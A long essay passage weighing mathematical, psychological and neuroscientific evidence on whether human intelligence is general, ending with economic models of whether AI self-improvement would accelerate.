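Chollet and LeCun have each used mathematics to argue that human intelligence is not general. Chollet's 2017 essay cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which he summarised as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". LeCun compared the number of functions a brain could compute with the number that exist. The theorem is true, and LeCun's conclusion about the numbers is right, but people disagree about what either implies for the problems that minds face.

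### The theorem and its smallest case

David Wolpert proved no-free-lunch theorems for learning from examples in 1996. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version for search. In their set-up, a problem f assigns a cost to each of a finite number of places, and an algorithm a decides where to look next from the costs it has found so far. For any two algorithms,

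Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the list of costs found after looking in m different places, and the sum runs over every possible problem f, each counted equally. Since the two sums match for every list d, any measure of success calculated from d has the same average too. An algorithm looking for the lowest cost does as well on average by moving towards higher costs as by moving towards lower ones, and neither beats looking at random.

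Suppose, for example, that a rule predicts a coin's third flip from the first two. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Each of the four possible openings (HH, HT, TH and TT) begins two of them, one ending in heads and the other in tails. Whatever the rule predicts after an opening, it is right for one of those two sequences and wrong for the other, so it is right for four of the eight overall. This holds for "repeat the last flip", "always predict heads" and every other rule.

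The proof depends on giving all eight sequences equal weight, which means assuming that the coin is fair and its flips are independent. If each flip had a 90 per cent chance of matching the one before, the rule "repeat the last flip" would be right 90 per cent of the time and the opposite rule 10 per cent.

### When the theorem applies

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a person, an octopus and random guessing all perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If this made human intelligence specialised, it would make everything else equally specialised, and the theorem could not support any comparison between minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quoted in MIRI's reply to Chollet, called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

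Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under shuffling, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by moving the same values to different places. With three places to search and a value of 0 or 1 at each, there are eight problems, and only 16 of the 256 sets of them are closed. With ten places, 2,048 of about 10^308 sets are closed.

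Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sets of problems found in nature are not drawn at random. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes a similar objection to a related result about probability distributions. A better reason to expect the condition to fail is that real problems have structure that shuffling would destroy. For instance, neighbouring points on a map of heights usually have similar heights, which a walker can use to find the valley. A shuffled map would not help the walker in this way, but the theorem gives every shuffled map the same weight as the real one.

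In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert agrees that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. But he denies that pointing to structure in the world is a sufficient answer, because a learner needs the right structure built in. He imagines two scientists who test the same learning methods on held-back data. One chooses the method that did best, and the other chooses the method that did worst. Over all possible problems, the two scientists' wins are equal when weighted by size. Nobody would follow the second scientist, but Wolpert argues that no one has formally stated the assumption that justifies preferring the first.

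Wolpert traces this worry to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) suggests that any starting assumption needs a justification, including the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Hume's question is serious for the philosophy of science, but it does not favour either side here, because it casts as much doubt on the prediction that people will fail at an unfamiliar task as on the prediction that they will succeed.

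Wolpert and Macready's result on what they call alignment is more useful for this dispute. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of its performance on each problem multiplied by the chance of meeting that problem. Two learners can therefore perform equally well on average over all possible problems while one does far better on the problems that occur. Any claim about how general a mind is must specify which problems count and how much weight each gets.

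### LeCun's count

LeCun presented his calculation as "a quasi-mathematical demonstration" in an interview clip, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. It has five steps.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each is either on or off, the brain receives a pattern of a million bits from that eye.
2. A yes-or-no visual task, such as saying whether a cat is in view, is a function that gives one answer for every possible pattern.
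3. With n fibres there are 2^n patterns. Each can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Three fibres give 8 patterns and 256 functions.
4. A million fibres give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.
5. A brain with S bits of adjustable state can be in 2^S different states. Each state computes one function, so the brain can realise at most 2^S of them.

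In the interview, LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but this is the number of patterns. The correct number is so much larger that it strengthens his conclusion. He did not put a figure on the brain's share, which he called a "tiny sliver". A generous allowance would be 100 trillion connections at 32 bits each, which makes S about 3.2 × 10^15. The fraction of functions within the brain's reach is then at most

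2^(3.2 × 10^15) / 2^(2^1,000,000) = 2^(3.2 × 10^15 − 2^1,000,000)

The number subtracted has 301,030 digits and S has only 16, so the brain's capacity barely affects the result. The fraction is roughly one in 2^(10^301,030). LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized", and Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

However, the result would be practically the same for any other physical system. A computer storing one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have far more states than a brain, but 10^80 is also negligible beside a number with 301,030 digits. The count therefore cannot be used to distinguish a person from a mouse, or either from the best machine anyone could build.

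The fraction is so small because nearly all of the functions have no pattern and can be specified only by listing their answer for every combination of inputs. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound under which at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, and at most one in about 524,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter. For a function of a million binary inputs, the list of answers is about 10^301,030 bits long. A brain could store the function only if it had a description shorter than that list by almost the list's entire length.

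No physical system could compute a patternless function of this size, because it would have nowhere to store the list of answers. Nor could any system learn one from examples, because the answers already seen would not help predict the next. People don't need to do either. A person who saw ten new patterns every second for 80 years would see about 25 billion, so most of LeCun's functions differ only in their answers to patterns that nobody will see.

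LeCun also made two arguments in the interview that do not depend on the count. In one, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He explained that neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and that after the operation, signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart in the cortex.

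This illustrates a built-in bias well, since vision relies on nearby points being related. But the scrambling destroys no information. Fibres from neighbouring points would still tend to fire together, and a scientist with recordings from them could work out the original layout. Like the octopus thought experiment, LeCun's example is evidence about one specialised system in the brain, not about the reasoning people could use to work around its limits.

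His other argument is about heat. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are a tiny part of the information needed to describe every molecule in it. People treat the rest as disorder, but LeCun suggested that the motions of the molecules might have a strong structure that "we are just not wired to perceive". If so, people could be missing patterns that another mind would find useful. The count cannot support this claim about structured problems, because almost all the functions counted have no pattern. People can also understand things they cannot perceive, as they did when they worked out that heat is the motion of molecules too small to see.

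### Generality by degrees

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky ranks four coin predictors from narrow to broad: a fixed guess of 73 per cent heads, Laplace's rule, a human being, and Solomonoff induction. He meant the ranking to hold for the kinds of environment the real world is likely to produce.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible bias θ of the coin, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it averages over these biases, giving more weight to those that fit the flips better. The chance of heads on the next flip is then

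∫θ^(M+1)(1−θ)^N dθ / ∫θ^M(1−θ)^N dθ = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any flips this gives 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 0.67, which is very close to the proportion of heads so far.

A score in bits of surprise shows how much this flexibility costs. A flip adds one bit if the rule gave the actual outcome a 50 per cent chance, two bits if it gave 25 per cent, and less than one bit if it gave more than 50 per cent. Lower totals are better. Over 225 flips, the totals are:

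| What the coin does | Always 50 per cent heads | Always 73 per cent heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 heads (about 73 per cent) | 225 | 190 | 193 |
| 16 heads (about 7 per cent) | 225 | 402 | 88 |
| 113 heads (about half) | 225 | 263 | 229 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 225 | 317 | 210 |

On the coin that it fits exactly, the fixed guess beats Laplace's rule by about four bits. On the coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, it loses by more than 300 bits. The no-free-lunch result still holds: if all sequences of 225 flips were equally likely, no rule would have a lower expected total than always saying 50 per cent. But the flexibility of Laplace's rule, as Yudkowsky put it, "may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive", since it adds less than four bits to the total when the coin is fair.

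Laplace's rule scores 210 on the repeating sequence because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order. A person who needed four repetitions to spot the pattern, and gave heads and tails equal odds until then, would score 12 bits by that point and very few afterwards. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the flips so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its total surprise can't exceed the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, and a very short program can print this one.

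Laplace's rule predicts better than people on some problems. Many people expect tails after a long run of heads, so the rule would often beat them on an ordinary biased coin unless they did the arithmetic. People also fail to find some patterns that short programs can produce. For example, a good random-number generator is a short program, but its output looks like noise to anyone without its starting value. The order, which Yudkowsky called informal, is therefore about breadth, and a broader predictor can still do worse on particular problems.

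The order also can let one calculation work for infinitely many tasks. Laplace's rule, for example, handles infinitely many possible coins with two running totals. Goldfeder and colleagues argue, alongside the no-free-lunch theorem, that a system with finite energy to divide among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so no definition of AGI that covers everything computable is feasible. This would follow if each task needed its own share of energy, but tasks that share a calculation don't.

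Goldfeder and colleagues apply their objection to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments. This measure gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem's result that all agents perform equally well on average does not apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no real system could get the best possible score, but some real systems could score higher than others.

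### How far human biases reach

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff induction makes general learning possible if the environment has some structure, even if no one specifies in advance what kind. Humans have much less computing power than Solomonoff induction requires, so their biases have to fit the structure that actually occurs. Natural selection could have tuned these biases to regularities found almost everywhere, such as the tendency of the same causes to have the same effects. It could also have tuned them to the particular animals, plants and people around our ancestors. The first kind of bias would work in chemistry or on the Moon, but the second might not.

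Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that problems from very different fields share structure. They turned tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on web pages, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. These networks are built to treat neighbouring points as related, as LeCun says the visual cortex is, but position in these tables meant nothing. The networks still learned, and the researchers proved limits on their error rates that accounted for most of their performance. In other tests, the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained versions of such models did the same. The researchers conclude that a model that favours simple patterns but can learn complicated ones when necessary suits a wide range of real problems.

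The same paper weakens the contrast between specialists and generalists. A system can hold many specialised methods, test each on held-back data and use whichever does best. The researchers found that this selection loses little accuracy even with many methods. It relies on the assumption that Wolpert says no one has formalised, but so does every scientist who trusts a successful test. A large enough collection of specialists with a good way of choosing between them would behave like a general learner.

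These results are about artificial networks, and people collected all of the data. LeCun could reply that people gather data on the problems they can already see, so a survey of such data would miss their blind spots. That objection is fair, and more mathematics about all possible functions cannot answer it. The relevant evidence is how people and other animals learn tasks unlike any their ancestors met.

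## What psychology, neuroscience and animal studies show about human generality

No experiment has measured how many unfamiliar tasks people can learn. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied narrower questions, such as whether one ability underlies all mental tests, whether people reason the same way about every subject, and which abilities separate people from apes.

### Mental tests

Charles Spearman first reported the positive correlations behind the g factor in 1904. He later proposed that they reflect a general intelligence that contributes to every score, and this quickly became the dominant theory, according to Marsman and Rhemtulla's *Guest Editors’ Introduction* (2022). In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, about eight broad abilities such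 as reasoning and memory in the middle, and g at the top. The correlations are among the best-replicated findings in psychology, but *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes a "lively debate" about what g is.

One possibility is that g is not an ability at all. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that separate abilities help each other to grow, as species in an ecosystem sometimes do. In this model, called mutualism, each ability x_i develops according to

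dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term is logistic growth at a rate set by a_i, towards a ceiling K_i that depends on a person's genes and environment. The second term is the help from other abilities, and M_ij sets how much ability j contributes to ability i. A larger vocabulary, for instance, helps a child to follow an explanation, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. Growth stops when

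x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

Suppose a typical person would reach a level of 100 on each of two abilities unaided, but each ability adds a fifth of its own level to the other. Both then settle at 125. Someone whose unaided level is 120 on the first ability and 100 on the second reaches about 146 on the first and 129 on the second. If the two unaided levels vary equally and independently across a population, the abilities will correlate at about 0.38. With ten abilities that each add a twentieth of their level to each of the others, every pair will correlate at about 0.21. A psychologist who tested these people would find a g factor, even though nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

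Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a mutualism model with equal links between abilities and a model with a single common cause can imply exactly the same correlations. Scores from a single occasion therefore cannot always separate the two, but changes over time may. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. They found that people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning and that better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than g theory did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary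 and Reasoning in Young Children*. Both studies were observational and covered only two abilities, so some unmeasured influence on both abilities could still be responsible.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, explains g differently. It develops a suggestion from 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. If each test drew on 10 of 40 independent processes and weighted them equally, two tests would share two or three processes on average and correlate at about 0.25, even if no process appeared in every test. Kovacs and Conway add that some processes, such as keeping attention on a goal, are used in many kinds of task, while others are used only for words or only for shapes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* summarizes the theory's central claim as "there is no general ability". According to *In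 Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one of the widely used processes cannot make up for weakness in another, so a single weak process can limit a person's scores on many tests.

Each account has critics. Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism should strengthen the correlations as children grow, but g is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the sampling account on the grounds that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, though van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind this objection are robust.

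If either account is right, people do not have the single ability that Good's argument seems to assume. But their minds would not be strictly specialised either, because different tasks would share mental work or improvement in one ability would spread to others. The spread may be small. In the example with two abilities, raising the first ability's ceiling by 20 per cent raised the second ability by only 3 per cent, and van der Maas and colleagues note that transfer in real development is often weak and limited to related abilities.

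### Detecting cheats

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, and drew much of their experimental support from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many add the 3 and leave out the 7. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate at around 10 per cent.

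People do much better when the rule is that you must be over 18 to drink beer. *Reason and less* reports that the success rate rises from about 6 per cent to about 80 per cent. According to Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, familiarity doesn't explain the difference. Only 5 to 30 per cent of people succeed with rules that describe facts, even everyday ones about what they eat for breakfast, while 65 to 80 per cent succeed when breaking the rule means cheating in an exchange. They found that people did just as well with exchanges they had never heard of, and that the pattern held among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

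One such exchange was "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root". Logically, the rule is broken only if someone has a tattoo and gets no cassava. People looking for cheats instead check those who took cassava and those who have no tattoo, so a social subject does not simply make them reason more logically. Cosmides concluded that natural selection had given people a system for detecting cheats, without which exchanges of favours could not have evolved.

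In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued for a broader mechanism, in which people learn a general scheme for permission ("if you do this, you must first do that") and apply it to any such rule. To test this, Cosmides and colleagues gave each of 75 students one version of a rule from an imaginary tribe. The versions differed only in the activity the rule regulated.

| Anyone doing this must wear a red rock on the ankle | Students who chose the right cards |
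|---|---|
| Going out at night | 20 of 25 (80 per cent) |
| Staying home at night | 13 of 25 (52 per cent) |
| Taking out the garbage | 11 of 25 (44 per cent) |

All three are permission rules, but only going out is a treat that someone might cheat to get. The differences favour Cosmides's account over Cheng and Holyoak's. Success rose to 72 per cent when the story presented the rock as protection against a hazard in the garbage. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this rise to a separate specialised system for precautions. They also report that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange without impairing reasoning about precautions.

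The lower scores also count against a purely specialised explanation. About half the students succeeded on rules where cheating brought no benefit, well above the usual range for descriptive rules. Some may have imagined a benefit, but a general grasp of permission could also have helped. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that people can do well even on descriptive rules if the story makes the possible exception stand out. Jerry Fodor objected that the social versions are easier because people have to enforce a rule, while in the abstract version they have to judge whether a rule is true.

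*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, published in 2024, reports that language models' reasoning also depends on the subject matter. These models have no evolutionary history of dealing with cheaters, so general learning can produce at least some effects of this kind. However, they learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up the pattern from it.

Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argue that an organism with a powerful general intelligence would not need a special system for exchange, so if people have one, any general mechanism must be relatively weak. This does not follow if the special system is faster or more reliable at a task that mattered every day. Computers that can run any program also have dedicated circuits for arithmetic. The experiments are better evidence that untrained people do not apply formal logic to every subject. They do not test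 how well people can learn to do so, and many students of logic do learn.

### Shared and specialised parts of the brain

Some regions of the brain respond mainly to one kind of input. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported in 1997 that a patch on the underside of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. Other regions respond to language. The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied a different set of regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes, which become more active when almost any task gets harder. He calls them the multiple-demand network. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that single neurons in the corresponding parts of monkeys' brains change what they respond to from one step of a task to the next.

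A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it. Studies of brain damage give better evidence of cause. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from prior knowledge. Damage to frontal and parietal regions chosen in advance predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked lower g in 241 patients to damage in a limited frontal and parietal network.

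Language regions lie beside the multiple-demand regions, so the same injury often affects both. *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, by Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, separated the effects of damage to each by comparing the 80 patients' injuries with maps from scans of healthy people. Patients who had lost more multiple-demand tissue tended to show a larger drop in fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to language regions had almost no correlation with it (0.04). Patients with more language damage instead tended to list fewer words beginning with a given letter in one minute. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on that study, and two colleagues argued that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought, partly because some people with almost no language left can still do arithmetic and solve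 logic problems.

These results favour a mixture of specialised and shared regions, but the evidence for shared regions is weaker than it looks. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave a standard puzzle test to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did badly, especially those with damage on the right, and damage to the multiple-demand network had no effect on scores.

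Differences in method may explain part of this conflict. Cipolotti and colleagues measured damage by the share of each injury that fell inside the network, whereas the 2018 study measured the volume of network tissue lost. A tiny injury entirely within the network would count as extreme on the first measure and slight on the second. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, which left a small group for comparison. But Cipolotti and colleagues also cite their own earlier study, in which right frontal damage impaired reasoning about shapes and left frontal damage impaired performance on a mainly verbal reasoning test. If that result holds up, even the ability to solve new problems is partly specialised.

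Results from other tests of frontal function are also mixed. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes earlier work in which a loss of fluid intelligence entirely explained why patients with frontal damage did badly at sorting cards by a changing rule, but not why they had trouble handling several tasks at once.

### The rewired ferrets

LeCun's thought experiment about a baby's optic nerve assumed that the visual cortex could not adapt to scrambled input. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has tried a related operation on newborn ferrets. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that normally passes signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that the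 auditory cortex then developed clusters of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does.

In a companion experiment, the ferrets learned to give one response to light and another to sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, they gave the response for light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated this ability. The animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

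The experiment is evidence that the cortex is flexible, since the input a region receives early in life partly determines what the region does. It is weaker evidence that any region can learn anything. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that the auditory cortex could use the new input because the auditory and visual areas already perform similar operations, and that detecting a light needs only a generic computation. They think the cortex cannot take on wholly new functions, even early in life. Telling stripes apart is a little more demanding than detecting a light, but nobody has shown that a rewired auditory cortex can do everything a visual cortex can. The surgery also left neighbouring points in the scene close together in the cortex, so the experiment does not test LeCun's random scrambling.

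Makin and Krakauer's explanation does not support the view that every mental task needs its own mechanism. If sight and hearing rely on similar operations, then two tasks that seem entirely different share much of their processing, as Yudkowsky suspected many human skills do.

### Apes, children and neurons

If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outdo apes by roughly the same margin on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing a suitable tool, and six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

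| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68 per cent | about 74 per cent |
| Chimpanzees | about 68 per cent | 33 to 36 per cent |
| Orangutans | about 59 per cent | 33 to 36 per cent |

Chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and using a stick to reach a reward, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people are born with a special talent for learning from others, and that they use it to acquire most other human skills from their culture.

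The test may be too blunt to support such a strong conclusion. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most of it. So did ravens, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If animals with such different brains get similar scores, the physical tasks probably miss much of what a bigger brain makes possible. Being tested by humans may also have helped the children on social tasks, though the apes had grown up in close contact with people. Because the children were so young, their results cannot show how much of an adult's advantage in physical reasoning comes from culture and how much from a brain that takes longer to mature.

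Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed evidence for g in animals. In some studies, individual mice or monkeys that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and comparisons between primate species found the same pattern. They judged the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but called for further tests of what the factor means. They also distinguished specialised skills that develop automatically with fixed content from those that start as flexible learning and become fast and automatic with practice, as reading does. An adult mind could therefore look like a collection of specialised skills even if many of them came from general learning. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that g is "a statistical abstraction,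 not a cognitive trait", for much the same reason that g in people is little evidence of how broad the human mind is. Their objection applies less directly to comparisons between species, where a common factor would at least show that abilities have tended to evolve together.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated the number of cells in brains by breaking tissue down into an even suspension, counting the nuclei in small samples and multiplying up. In 2009, they reported an average of 86 billion neurons in four men's brains, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. These are roughly the numbers expected for a primate brain enlarged to human size. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons in total, but only 5.6 billion in the cortex. The counts suggest that human brains are larger versions of a common primate design, which fits the idea that humans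 have more of an ability that other primates share. But neuron numbers cannot fully explain human intelligence. In 2014, another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure.

### Culture and the individual mind

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans owe their dominance to what they learn from each other rather than to individual reasoning. He describes well-equipped European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. The explorers could reason and urgently needed to find a way to survive, but they lacked the local knowledge.

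People who have such knowledge don't always understand it. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women remove the cyanide from bitter manioc by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. Someone who reasoned independently and skipped the later steps because they seemed pointless could slowly poison a family without noticing at first, because the remaining cyanide takes years to do damage. Copying older relatives would avoid this. Henrich thinks that practices like this improve over generations as people copy whoever seems successful, often without anyone working out why they work.

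A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues supports this. People in chains of five tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes, and each person started from settings passed on by the previous person. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of the physics did not improve.

*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two main hypotheses about the runaway process that could have tripled the size of the human brain. In Henrich's version of the cultural hypothesis, useful knowledge favoured better learners, who then accumulated more knowledge. The other hypothesis is that brains grew because people competed to outwit each other. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives individual reasoning a larger role than Henrich does. He argues that people evolved to use cause and effect to make traps and weapons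 and to make poisonous plants safe to eat, and that language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability. People could then apply ideas about objects, forces and places to abstract subjects by analogy, which would explain how specialised systems could give rise to science.

Henrich's examples are strong evidence that a lone person cannot quickly rediscover what a society has learned over centuries, but weaker evidence that reasoning contributed little to that knowledge. Trial and error can improve a wheel in small steps, but it is hard to see how copying alone could have produced relativity. Henrich's account supports Chollet's claim that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. But cultural learning also requires the kind of broad learning ability that Yudkowsky attributes to people, since children pick up the language and skills of whichever society raises them.

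These findings make it unlikely that the mind is either a single all-purpose reasoner or only a collection of narrow tools. People find the same puzzle much easier when it concerns cheats, and damage to the brain's language regions can leave reasoning about shapes intact. Neither result would be expected of a single all-purpose reasoner. Some brain regions also work harder on almost any difficult task, which would not be expected if the mind had only narrow tools. The most plausible picture is that the brain combines flexible systems, shared across many tasks, with specialised ones, and acquires most of its skills from other people. "General-purpose" is a fair description of what such a brain can learn with enough teaching and time, but a much poorer description of how it works or what it could discover alone.

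How much each part contributes is still unknown. The evidence on the multiple-demand network conflicts, and the ape comparison stops at an age when children have barely begun to learn their culture's knowledge. Nobody can ethically raise a child without culture to see how much reasoning ability would develop. The studies also describe how evolution and upbringing produced one kind of mind, and engineers could combine the same parts in different proportions.

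## The case that self-improvement would accelerate

Good assumed that each improvement in machine intelligence makes the next one easy enough to achieve, but he supported this with little more than a guess about costs. Later writers restated his premise as a condition that self-improving machines might or might not meet. Economists then wrote an equation in which the condition depends on two numbers that researchers can try to measure.

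### From Good's guess to a condition

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, so percentage gains in intelligence do not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. A steady gain of 10 per cent would make the machines about 11 times as intelligent after 25 generations and nearly 14,000 times after 100. Chalmers suspected that the gains might even grow. He thought Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer and most people design nothing of importance. But Turing and his contemporaries started from the same stock of ideas, so the comparison suggests that ability matters a great deal at any one moment, without showing whether good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.

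The thesis also describes growth per generation rather than per year. If every generation takes the same time to build, proportional gains produce exponential growth. Growth can be faster than exponential only if the proportional gains increase or the generations get shorter.

In the 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up". He compared it to owning a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it earns interest on the interest. In his view, people have improved their technology with much the same brains throughout, whereas an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be reinvesting. He considered a steady pace unlikely because returns would then have to diminish at exactly the right rate. By 2013, he was calling for formal models of the returns on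 cognitive reinvestment that people could test against history. Such models are needed because reinvestment alone does not make growth blow up. Even in the bond example, reinvested interest grows at a steady percentage rate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant, linear when recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of intelligence, and faster than exponential when recalcitrance falls.

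Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. For example, a machine that had just learned to read with understanding could soon read a whole library. He therefore thought it unlikely that machines would take decades to go from human-level to far greater intelligence. But nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, and calculating it from the rate of progress after the fact doesn't provide a forecast. Economists could at least begin to estimate it, because they had records of research effort and its results in many industries.

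### The standard model

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology, partly to explain why growth in rich countries had stayed steady while the number of researchers rose enormously. Applied to AI, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability), L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve only 52 per cent more. The other parameter, β, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers stays the same. Each doubling of A cuts it by 29 per cent if β = 0.5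 and by 41 per cent if β = 0.75.

As long as people do the research and their number grows by a constant percentage each year, A settles into exponential growth at λ/β times that percentage, for a wide range of parameter values. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and λ = 0.6, A grows by 4.8 per cent a year if β = 0.5 and by 3.2 per cent if β = 0.75.

The outcome is much less stable if AI systems do the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains the step that recent models take. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

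dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

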